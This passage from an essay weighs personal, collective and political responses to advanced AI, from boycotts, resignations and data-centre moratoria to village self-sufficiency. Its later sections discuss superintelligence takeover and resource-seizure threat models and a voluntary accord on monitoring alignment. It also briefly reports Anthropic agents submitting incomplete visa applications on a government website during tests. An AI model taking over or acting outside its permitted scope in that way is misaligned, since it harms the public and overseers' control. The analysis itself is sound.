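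The study looked at social media. AI tools could be less of a trap, because a person can use a chatbot to translate a letter without caring whether anyone else has one. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American users of generative AI would want about $98 on average to give it up for a month. This figure corresponds to the first row of the table. It doesn't separate the usefulness of the tools from the disadvantage of being the only person without them. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask what users would pay for everyone to lose access.

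Competition seems more likely than fear of missing out to trap people into using AI. Suppose AI lets every job applicant send ten times as many applications while the number of jobs stays the same. Each application is then a tenth as likely to succeed. Applicants who use AI are no better off than before, but anyone who refuses has a tenth of their former chance of getting a job.

Opting out is easier when people do it together, as parents do when they agree to keep smartphones from their children. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment about a proposed American ban on TikTok. Participants valued other social apps much more if everyone left TikTok at once than if only one person did.

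### Two weeks without mobile internet

Refusing a technology can be good for someone even if nobody else refuses it. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, a randomised trial with 467 people. Their average age was 32, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. For two weeks, an app blocked all internet access on their phones but allowed calls and texts, and they could still go online with a computer. One group started at once, and the other served as a comparison for two weeks before starting.

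In the group that started immediately, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Two weeks after the block ended, it had risen to 265, still 16 per cent below the starting level. Participants also spent more time outdoors, exercising and seeing people in person. The table gives the size of each improvement as the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The last column converts this into a share of people, assuming the changes follow a bell curve.

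| Outcome | Size of improvement | Share who improved |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.56 | About 71% |
| Well-being | 0.45 | About 67% |
| Sustained attention | 0.23 | About 59% |

Castelo and colleagues also report that 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes. This is only slightly above the 87.5 per cent that would be expected without any treatment if each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance and the three were independent.

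The effect on depression was larger than the usual effect of antidepressants. But antidepressant trials normally compare the drug with a placebo, while everyone in this trial knew when their internet was blocked and may have expected to feel better. Expectation is less likely to explain the improvement in attention, which the researchers measured with a computer task.

Of the 467 volunteers who promised to block the internet for just two weeks, 266 set up the app and only 119, about one in four, kept the block active for at least 10 of the 14 days. The trial is fairly good evidence that disconnecting can help and that it is hard to do alone. It doesn't show whether giving up AI would have similar benefits, since the app blocked maps, news and social media along with chatbots.

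### Employers, missing staff and built-in AI

Refusing AI at work can have far worse consequences than leaving TikTok. Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees in April 2025 that using AI well was now a basic expectation and would count in their performance reviews. Teams that wanted more staff would first have to show why AI could not do the work. In August, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said he had given engineers until the end of the week to start using AI coding tools. He fired some of those who missed the deadline without a good reason.

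Customers have a different problem when a company replaces its staff with AI. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and said customers would always be able to speak to a person. Klarna had commercial reasons to change course, but a patient with only one health provider has less influence. Therapists at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, included a 24-hour protest against AI in a five-day hunger strike. Molnar reports that their union supports a Californian bill that would keep a licensed professional responsible for any therapy that AI offers.

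Companies also add AI to products that people already own. The analyst Sara Watson told Harvard Gazette that people object to the lack of consent when AI appears in their devices and software. Refusing it can be awkward even when a version without AI exists. Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that the company had told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept its Copilot AI at a higher price or cancel. According to the regulator, Microsoft still sold the old plan at the old price, but showed subscribers this option only after they had started to cancel.

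AI is already what Illich called a radical monopoly in some jobs, but not in most of daily life.

Some people who refuse AI avoid thinking about these costs by insisting that it is useless. *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* (2026) compares them to the people in George Orwell's essay on Salvador Dalí who could not admit that a repulsive man was a great artist. People who use AI make the opposite mistake when they deny its ethical problems because they find it useful. Just as a vegetarian can like the taste of meat, someone who refuses AI can admit that it would save them an hour a day.

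### Legal rights to refuse

In June 2023, 94 per cent of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a right to "digital integrity" in the cantonal constitution. The right includes protection against the abuse of personal data and a right to a life offline. The clause gives residents a strong argument if a public office accepts forms only through a website. It helps them much less against a bank or an employer, because Swiss contract and labour law is mostly federal.

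People in the European Union have a narrower right that applies to private companies. Under Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, people can object when a machine alone makes a decision with serious consequences, such as refusing a loan. The right has exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that another law permits. Under the first two exceptions, people can still ask for a human to review the decision.

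In 2023 the EU's highest court extended this protection to credit scores when lenders rely on them heavily. But a company can avoid the rule by having a person make the final decision with the machine's advice. That person must be able to change the result, but an employee with two minutes per case will probably approve most of the machine's suggestions. Article 22 also applies only to decisions about people, so a customer cannot use it to demand human service.

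Workers who simply dislike AI have little protection. American employers must accommodate sincere religious objections unless the cost to the business would be substantial. An Amish accountant might therefore have a claim, but a colleague who refuses AI because of its electricity use probably would not. Unions can sometimes get more than individual workers can. When IBM in Japan used AI to help set wages, a metal and information workers' union asked a Tokyo labour commission to make the company disclose the data behind the system. Molnar reports that the two sides settled on terms that favoured the union.

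These rights make refusal easier without requiring anyone else to refuse. Rights to withhold work from training are similar. EU copyright law, for example, lets authors and artists exclude their work from commercial data mining if they say so in machine-readable form.

### Resigning from an AI company

Jacob Coxon's accusation when he left Anthropic, that the companies were "gambling with our lives", suggests an argument from complicity:

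1. AI companies impose a serious risk of death on people who have not agreed to it.
2. A researcher's work helps them to do so.
3. Nobody should help to impose such a risk, even if someone else would do the work instead.
4. So the researcher should leave.

The usual objection to refusing to work on advanced AI is that it leaves the work to less cautious people. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take it and do the work faster. Someone who considers only consequences should tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored George's integrity, because it treated his deepest commitments as one more item to weigh.

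George could slow the work by taking the job and doing it badly, but a researcher who works hard at an AI company speeds it up, whatever their private doubts. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and replaces one who leaves with someone 90 per cent as productive. It loses a tenth of one person's work, or 0.01 per cent of its research. That loss is tiny, but losing one cautious voice in a thousand usually has little effect too. The objection that leaving makes the remaining staff less cautious is much stronger for someone who can delay a release, or who leads a safety team that would break up without them. A researcher who studies how to keep AI under control may also do more good than harm by staying.

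The objection that a replacement would be worse can also excuse almost anything, since nearly every worker could make it. People who stay can answer the suspicion that they are making excuses by writing down in advance what the company would have to do to make them leave, and sharing it with someone outside the company. They should also be able to name a decision that went differently because they were there.

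A resignation can have much more influence through what the public learns from it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them for former employees too. A PauseAI volunteer told Huck, in *The people fighting back against an AI future*, that she had helped to organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. His superiors at Anthropic soon called for a slowdown as well, but Amodei attributed his own call to the year's security incidents, so it is hard to say how much Coxon contributed.

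Coxon also had good timing, because the companies had just disclosed some of those incidents. The tenth researcher to resign with the same warning will probably get less attention than the first, unless they bring new information.

Someone may also leave without expecting to change anything. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building an atomic bomb. The project finished its bomb without him. Leaving freed him to campaign against nuclear weapons, and he had done so for about fifty years when he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

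### Whether a boycott could undo AI

Cecile sympathises with people who refuse AI and lists many of the harms they cite, from mass surveillance to lost jobs. She argues that boycotts might help, but that people cannot uninvent AI or "boycott it out of existence", and can barely regulate it in any way that matters. She wants her readers to adapt to AI and fight over its future, whether or not they adopt it.

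An essay on Tech Policy Press takes the opposite view, that AI will not inevitably be everywhere "if enough of us don't engage". The two claims are compatible, because the essay's claim holds only if enough people refuse. Collective traps make that number hard to reach, since each person who refuses is worse off at once and benefits only if many others follow. Companies, armies and police forces also buy AI, and they are unlikely to join a consumer boycott. Even if every AI company went bankrupt, people would still have the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

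Consumers have sometimes kept a technology out of a market. In the late 1990s British shoppers objected to genetically modified food, and within about two years most large supermarkets had removed it from their own brands. European governments also stopped approving new modified crops for several years. But shoppers could buy ordinary tomatoes for about the same price, and the supermarkets knew which ingredients to remove. AI is harder to avoid because customers often don't know it is being used, as when an insurer uses it to sort claims.

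Cecile is therefore probably right that a boycott cannot undo AI, but it can still achieve something smaller. A few large customers could persuade a company to offer a version without AI, and readers could persuade a publisher to stop using AI illustrations. A boycott can also recruit people for politics. In the 1790s perhaps 300,000 Britons gave up sugar grown by enslaved people. This did not end the slave trade, but many of them also signed petitions, and Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. This is also a reason to doubt Cecile's low opinion of regulation, because a law binds people who would never join a boycott.

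### Purity mistaken for influence

Individual refusal typically fails when people mistake avoiding complicity for changing what others do. A writer on the newsletter thesoviette admits that a long boycott of Apple products was "personally gratifying, socially useless". There is nothing wrong with boycotting for personal satisfaction. Someone who avoids chatbots to protect their concentration succeeds if they concentrate better, whether or not OpenAI notices.

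The mistake may lead people who want to influence the industry to spend their effort on the wrong things. Someone could spend an evening removing every trace of AI from a phone, when asking a school to give pupils an alternative to its chatbot might help hundreds of families, including some who lack the means to refuse alone. Insisting on purity can also drive away allies. Cecile writes that her communities have been tearing each other apart over AI for months, and that people have called her a shill and a fascist for doubting that boycotts will work.

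People who want their refusal to have influence should be able to name a decision it could change and the person who makes that decision. Carmen Mitchell and Quiñonez, librarians at California State University San Marcos, tell students that refusal is criticism, not fear, and urge them to ask professors why they need a particular AI tool and what it automates. Quietly avoiding the tool changes only the student's own work, but a professor who is asked and has no good answer may drop it for the whole class.

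## Whether withdrawal can protect anyone from advanced AI

People who doubt that refusing AI will change the industry may still hope that refusing it will protect them. Whether it does depends on how each harm reaches them. Giving up AI removes the harms that come from a person's own use of it, but not those that come through markets, governments or the air, which affect even people who have never used a computer.

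### Which harms distance reduces

| Harm | Does withdrawal help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction and loss of skill | Largely | They come mostly from a person's own use |
| Unemployment | Partly | A household that grows food needs less income, but it still has to sell something |
| Surveillance | Partly | People without devices leave fewer records, but others still record them |
| War | Hardly | Bombs may miss a remote farm, but shortages and refugees will reach it |
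| Engineered disease | Hardly | Visitors and traders carry infections |
| Loss of control of a superintelligence | Not at all | Its effects would cover the whole planet |

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI to make distraction worse. Companies already test different versions of their products to see which hold people's attention, and AI could search for psychological weaknesses far more efficiently. Someone without a smartphone avoids most of this, and that protection may become more valuable as distraction gets worse. But as more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who don't use it will find it harder to take part in the culture around them.

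A family that grows its own food can still eat if wages collapse. But it still has to buy tools and medicine, and if it earns the money by selling handmade tables, it competes with automated factories that might sell similar tables for a tenth of the price.

Isolation can sometimes keep a disease out. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the naval governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and the territory recorded no deaths from influenza. In neighbouring Western Samoa, officials let a ship with sick passengers land, and about a fifth of the population died. But American Samoa was surrounded by ocean and had a navy to enforce the quarantine. A withdrawn community that still sells vegetables at a town market has neither protection, and an engineered disease might spread for weeks before anyone felt ill.

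Self-sufficiency works best against temporary disasters. If AI agents shut down the power grid for a month, a village with wells and wood stoves would do much better than a city. It would have no such advantage in the scenario that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, in which a superintelligence uses up the energy and materials that everyone needs to live.

### A village beside an automated economy

If a village of 1,000 people owned 5,000 acres, grew their own food and used no AI, while AI did nearly all the work in the country around them, they would still need outsiders to recognise their title to the land and keep armed intruders off it. They would also need outside courts to settle disputes with neighbours, and hospitals for whatever the village nurse couldn't treat.

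The courts could be the hardest of these to use. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help write and interpret laws, which might become too complicated for people to follow without help. The villagers might then need an AI system to defend their right to live without AI. They could hire an outsider to use it for them, much as the Amish hire drivers, but they would have no way to check the advice.

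At present, villagers like these help to pay for such services with their taxes, and politicians want their votes. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains why both could lose their weight without any AI system seizing power:

1. Economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
2. Competition will push companies and states to replace people with AI.
3. Companies and states will then have less reason to serve people.
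4. People who lose influence over the economy will also lose influence over politics and culture, and the reverse.

Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. Consumer spending, which mostly comes from those wages, makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. Governments educate children partly because they need skilled workers to tax. Even dictators need soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and used machines as police would not depend on its citizens in any of these ways.

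Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens more easily because they tax them less. The comparison only partly supports premise 3. Norway has earned huge sums from oil and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. Rich countries also spend a great deal on pensioners, who no longer work. But pensioners vote, the state still needs their children's taxes, and every state so far has needed at least some of its citizens.

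Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a world where people stay rich but lose their say in how society develops. The village could be comfortable in that world for a long time. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get basic necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or companies stop making what humans need.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that this account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out human resistance, which could slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He expects that the mere anticipation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". The votes against data centres in November's elections fit his view better than a picture of passive decline.

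Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but argue that companies will use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers, and it has to come from people who take part in politics. The villagers would benefit from a successful campaign, but if they had withdrawn from public life as well as from AI, they would have done nothing to help it. They might also suffer in the upheaval that Jedlička expects.

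### What happens to the village's land

Suppose the village's land is worth $10,000 an acre, earns $300 an acre each year after costs, and is subject to a 1 per cent annual property tax. The tax takes $100 of the $300. If demand from the AI economy triples the price of land, the tax takes all $300. At $60,000 an acre, the village loses $1.5 million a year by staying where it is.

Governments can prevent this. American states give farmland tax relief, usually by taxing it on its value as a farm. But a legislature can repeal the relief, and governments can force owners to sell. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed a city to take people's homes for a private development, although many states have since restricted the practice.

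The villagers might also choose to leave. At $60,000 an acre, a family of five with an equal share could sell its land for $1.5 million, and the buyer could build next to the school. The village could stop such sales by owning everything in common, but then people who wanted to leave would have to give up their share.

How much demand for land would grow is uncertain. The economist Noah Smith has suggested reserving land for people, and a reader of his newsletter, Noahpinion, objected that data centres occupy very little. The buildings do take up little land, but a one-gigawatt data centre run entirely on solar power would need roughly 25,000 acres of panels, five times the area of the village. The rate of growth in land use matters more than the amount used at the start. If the AI economy used 0.01 per cent of the world's land and doubled its use every two years, it would pass 1 per cent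 after about 13 years and need all of it after another 13.

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith uses comparative advantage to explain why he thinks people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything. Comparative advantage is the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least. If an hour of computing power earns $1,000 designing drugs and only $50 keeping accounts, its owner will leave the accounts to a person. This works as long as something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. It can fail if people and AI compete for the same energy. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* quotes Smith's warning that AI's owners could bid up energy prices until people could not afford food.

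Smith expects governments to intervene. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, he proposes limiting the energy that goes to data centres as the "one simple super-regulation" that would stop AI from crowding people out. The limit would be easier to enforce than thousands of rules about jobs. But it would also reduce the income of the companies that, in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, provide most of the government's revenue. Smith's proposal therefore depends on the state still putting its citizens first when it no longer needs their taxes.

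### Whether a superintelligence would leave people alone

Some people hope that the human and AI economies will separate. They argue that a superintelligence would come to want things that people have no use for, and would find most of its energy and materials in space, since Earth has only about 0.0003 per cent of the solar system's mass. People would go back to trading food, crafts and care with one another. The village's way of life would then be normal, and people's descendants might feel as if superintelligence had never happened.

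This argument assumes that the AI's goals lead it away from Earth and that it leaves before doing much damage. A new superintelligence would start on Earth, where the power stations, mines and factories already are, and would at first need much the same resources as people. Defenders of the argument concede that this period would be extremely dangerous. They also think the AI might attack if people built a second superintelligence to serve them, because it would be a competitor. Peaceful separation would then require people to keep to a permanent ban on building superintelligence. A ban adopted before the first superintelligence was built could prevent the danger altogether.

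Even an AI that worked mostly in space might take Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, imagines one that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a hole for Earth would cost it about 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would not send the money to everyone who asked. (If the hole could not follow Earth around its orbit, the collectors would need a ring-shaped gap, which would cost about 90,000 times as much. That would still be a tiny share.)

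Yudkowsky's comparison shows that an indifferent AI won't necessarily spare people just because doing so would take few resources, but an AI that cared about them even slightly might. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that training on human writing could plausibly leave an AI with some concern for people. Most people, after all, would not want to wipe out a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if they could spare it safely and with little effort. Nobody knows whether training produces such concern or whether it would last. The octopuses would also live on human terms, and an AI with this much concern might similarly keep people alive without letting them run their own village.

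### Reserves for people who want no AI

In a reserve, people would not have to rely on the hope that AI will leave them alone, because somebody would enforce a promise that it will. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would restrict AI-driven growth to special economic zones that both could monitor. The scenario makes about 99 per cent of the world a historic or nature preserve and leaves the rest for industrial zones and dense new settlements.

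The village could do very well under this plan. Every citizen would receive a dividend, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035, so the villagers could buy any medicine they wanted. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that such payments give a government power over everyone it supports.

*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a critique of the scenario's plan for land, asks who would maintain the preserves and what would happen to people who refused to leave an industrial zone. It warns that a market in protected land would mostly preserve the neighbourhoods of the rich. One commenter replies that early superintelligence would need at most 1 per cent of the Earth's surface. The plan depends on the US and China keeping their agreement for more than a decade. Around 2040 they would give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and the village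 would then depend on AI for its defence.

*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes reserving the Earth or the whole solar system for humans for ever, so that people no longer have to fear for their own survival and can think clearly about what should happen in the rest of the universe. Reserving one star system would be a tiny sacrifice, since there are perhaps a septillion. But the proposal assumes that AI safety has already succeeded and that people control the outcome.

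*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* goes further and would let anyone move to a galaxy where AGI was banned. ("Fooming" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.) Nobody outside could interfere, even if the inhabitants were about to destroy themselves with an engineered disease. An AI would have to enforce the ban, and it would probably need to stay more capable than the inhabitants for ever. The inhabitants would therefore depend completely on one AI's good behaviour, even though they were the people who wanted least to do with AI. The proposal's author gives it less than a 1 per cent chance of happening. The proposal is mainly meant as a test for people who would trust an AI to improve itself and run the world, since such an AI ought to be able to keep this promise for trillions of years.

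### The Amish and the Neanderthals

The Amish are an obvious model for the village because they live well beside a far more powerful society. But their neighbours are humans who can sympathise with them, share many of their beliefs and buy their furniture with wages from ordinary jobs. The village might have no such neighbours in an economy run by AI.

Industrial America treated other separate communities much worse than it treated the Amish. In an 1868 treaty, the United States reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land three years later. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux refused because they wanted the land back. The Amish have never had to defend anything their neighbours wanted as badly as that gold.

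The Neanderthals are a bleaker comparison. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread through Europe. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, a changing climate and their small population contributed. The two groups also had children together, and most people outside Africa have about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. Some people therefore expect AI to absorb humanity gradually instead of killing it.

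People cannot have children with an AI, so it could absorb them only through the devices and habits they adopted. A village could lose its members this way without being attacked. Even if it kept as large a share of its young people as the Amish do, a village with two children per couple would shrink to about a fifth of its size in ten generations. The comparison with Neanderthals fails in another respect, because they did not create modern humans and could not set any conditions before modern humans arrived, whereas people are still building AI and can decide what to build and which rules to impose first.

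### Relying on a protection that others maintain

Withdrawal can protect a way of life only if someone else keeps the wider world safe. If there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, villagers who have withdrawn face the same chance. They can lower their own risk of distraction, but they depend on governments and developers to lower their risk of being killed.

Withdrawal typically fails when people rely on a protection that they do nothing to maintain. Parents who refuse to vaccinate a child rely on other families in a similar way. If nearly everyone else in town vaccinates, the child will probably be safe, and the parents may conclude that vaccines were unnecessary. But if enough families stop vaccinating for the same reason, the child is in danger again.

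A village of 1,000 people could fairly answer that it has almost no influence over AI policy anyway. That is a good reason not to blame the villagers for the outcome, but it does not make them safer. The answer is much weaker for a large movement, whose members could have voted and campaigned.

People who do without a technology can still help maintain the conditions that let them refuse it. In the 1960s Amish leaders formed a committee to negotiate with the government over the military draft. The Amish generally avoid going to court, so a Lutheran pastor led the group that organised the defence in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. A community without AI could likewise send someone to testify for limits on data centres' use of energy and land.

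## Where the three responses lead to the same actions

A villager who testified for limits on data centres, a campaigner who fears extinction, a truck driver who fears for his job and a neighbour who can't sleep because of the noise could all support the same limits without agreeing on how fast AI should advance. The three responses also overlap when one person holds two of them, and when one side's tactics help the other side reach its goal.

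### Opposition to data centres

*Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports that American local governments adopted more than 300 bans and moratoria on data centres between 2023 and the end of June 2026, the vast majority of them in 2026. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). The National League of Cities' tracker lists only 76 local governments, three of which have permanent bans, but it is incomplete, according to *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* (Farmington Voice, 2026). Georgia alone has nearly 40 local moratoria, and Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* counts more than 30 in North Carolina.

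Voters have mostly taken the same side. The website Ballotpedia counted 47 local votes on data centres in 2026 up to the day after the midterms, and 46 favoured tighter control (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). A week after the election, Boise, Idaho, suspended construction of "mega data centers", although nobody had applied to build one. Councils are sometimes more divided. In October the Memphis council rejected an 18-month moratorium in a 6–6 tie, then passed a 135-day one by 7 votes to 5.

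Opponents of data centres in North Carolina most often mention electricity, water, noise and the effect on neighbours. Bernie Sanders objects because of the dangers of AI itself. In March he introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress passes laws that protect the public from those dangers. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House in June, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026). People can support that bill whether they worry about superintelligence or have never thought about it.

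The allies would probably split once a company made a good offer. St. Louis obtained about $15 million in community benefits for supporting a proposed data centre. If a company also supplied its own electricity and used very little water, many neighbours would have no complaint left. The campaigner who fears extinction would gain nothing, because the same chips would train the same models. Moving the project to another state would also satisfy the neighbours but not the campaigner or the truck driver. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina predict that moratoria will move projects in this way. If the state doesn't build data centres, they wrote, "it gets built somewhere else", perhaps in Virginia or overseas.

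They may be right about a single town, but hundreds of moratoria could still delay construction and raise its cost. The counts don't show how much computing power they have delayed. Most of the pauses last a year or less, developers have challenged some in court, and several local governments have rescinded or replaced theirs. A statewide rule is harder to avoid, and in July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first one. She chose a narrower measure than the legislature's bill, which would have imposed a one-year pause on permits for data centres drawing more than 20 megawatts.

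A town that refuses a data centre also withdraws in a small way, since it declines to take part in building AI. But its residents can still use chatbots that run in data centres elsewhere.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has supporters who disagree about speed itself. Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown earlier in September. On the 29th he signed the accord with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, whose chief executives had asked for one. The others were Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It fits on one page, and each company promises to do four things:

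1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works.
3. Have an independent auditor or evaluator check it too.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the results and see that the company fixes any problems.

A company could keep all four promises and still train its next model as fast as possible. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the promises have no common auditor or testing method. There is also no formal way to enforce them, although Trump called them "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

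Trump offered the accord as an alternative to legislation, praising "self-policing". Amodei and Altman got rivals to accept outside checks. One of those rivals, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes an industry-wide slowdown but welcomed the accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's wording that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Both people who want a law and people who hope to avoid one could accept that wording because it leaves the next step open.

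On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which gives it until about 1 February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, is considering requiring companies to report incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he discussed a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests.

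Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of the force, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. He has also warned companies against using safety concerns to get rules that keep competitors out, which is Andreessen's complaint about bootleggers.

Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they agreed:

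| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring alignment |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. The signatories promised to fix problems, but not to stop training until they had done so, even if the auditor finds a serious one. Trump's position and Amodei's would differ on whether to stop training in that case.

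### Companies whose founders feared AI

People who feared AI founded several of the companies now competing to build the most capable systems. Shane Legg helped found DeepMind in 2010 and soon afterwards called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Musk and Altman helped start OpenAI in 2015, partly because they did not trust Google, which had bought DeepMind, to develop AI safely. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence.

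A founder of this kind may honestly want AI to advance more slowly while making it advance faster. The usual justification is:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not we take part.
2. The outcome depends heavily on how careful the leading developers are.
3. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, set standards that rivals copy and get a hearing from governments.
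4. So careful people should run such a company and keep it at the frontier.

Some evidence supports premise 3. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to how dangerous its models became, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. More recently, Altman promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators. But companies write these policies themselves and can loosen them, as OpenAI did when it allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a risky system.

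Critics reply that each new entrant adds to the race by bringing in investors, bidding for researchers and giving every other company another rival. In 2022 Anthropic had a working chatbot and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Google's managers declared a "code red", and Anthropic released its own chatbot, Claude, in March 2023. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race, and OpenAI, which started it, had also been founded in the name of safety.

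The disagreement is about whether a careful company lowers the total risk by joining the race. Suppose four companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and each would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. A fifth company then joins, with the same chance of winning as the others but only a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The total risk falls from 20 to 18 per cent. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises each company's risk by a ninth, the total returns to 20 per cent. The careful company therefore has to be much safer than the others and add very little to the pressure on them. Both are hard for a company that must keep up with its rivals.

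Acting on the first premise also makes it more likely to come true, as when a founder says that superintelligence is coming anyway and then raises billions of dollars to build it.

Founders could make the argument easier to trust by saying when they would drop out of the race. OpenAI did so in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Anthropic and OpenAI would presumably each call themselves safety-conscious, so the promise means little unless each is willing to accept the other's claim.

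### Shelters and cities with few rules

Some technology executives have prepared places to retreat to. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and a piece of land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. He had in mind disasters such as an engineered virus or an AI that attacked people. A year later Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, guessed in the same magazine that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had made some preparations of this kind. Zuckerberg's estate in Hawaii includes an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet.

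Executives with shelters would suffer less than their customers from some of the harms their companies might cause, such as a long power cut, which is a fair reason for wanting outsiders involved in decisions about such risks. Shelters don't explain why executives accept a risk of extinction, because they would be useless against a hostile superintelligence. Altman made this point in 2023, when an interviewer asked about his bunker. Owning a shelter also doesn't prove that someone is reckless, since careful people prepare for emergencies too.

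Founders of new cities and jurisdictions keep the technology but leave existing rules behind, unlike an Amish church, which limits its machines but stays under American law. In 2008 the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel gave $500,000 to an institute that hoped to build cities at sea. Próspera, a zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets businesses in regulated industries choose the rules of a foreign country on its list or propose their own. Thiel and Andreessen have invested in a fund that backs it. As a candidate in 2023, Trump proposed up to ten new "freedom cities" on federal land, and supporters have since asked for exemptions from federal regulators there.

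Such places could do little to speed up frontier AI now. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of electricity and chips whose export the American government restricts, and a resort island has neither. These places could do more to speed up medicine. Próspera has already hosted a company selling an experimental gene therapy, and a treatment designed by AI might reach volunteers there years before American regulators approved it. That is a serious attraction for someone who thinks delay causes deaths.

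Moving away to escape rules is easiest to defend when the people who leave also bear the risk, as when an adult tries an unproven treatment and mainly endangers himself. A laboratory that trained a superintelligence on an island would endanger everybody, including people who had not moved there or agreed to the risk.

Jurisdictions of this kind also depend on the governments their founders want to escape. Honduras's Congress repealed the law behind Próspera in 2022, and the developers responded that December with a claim for nearly $11 billion. In 2024 the country's Supreme Court ruled such zones unconstitutional.

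### Whether PauseAI and e/acc should switch sides

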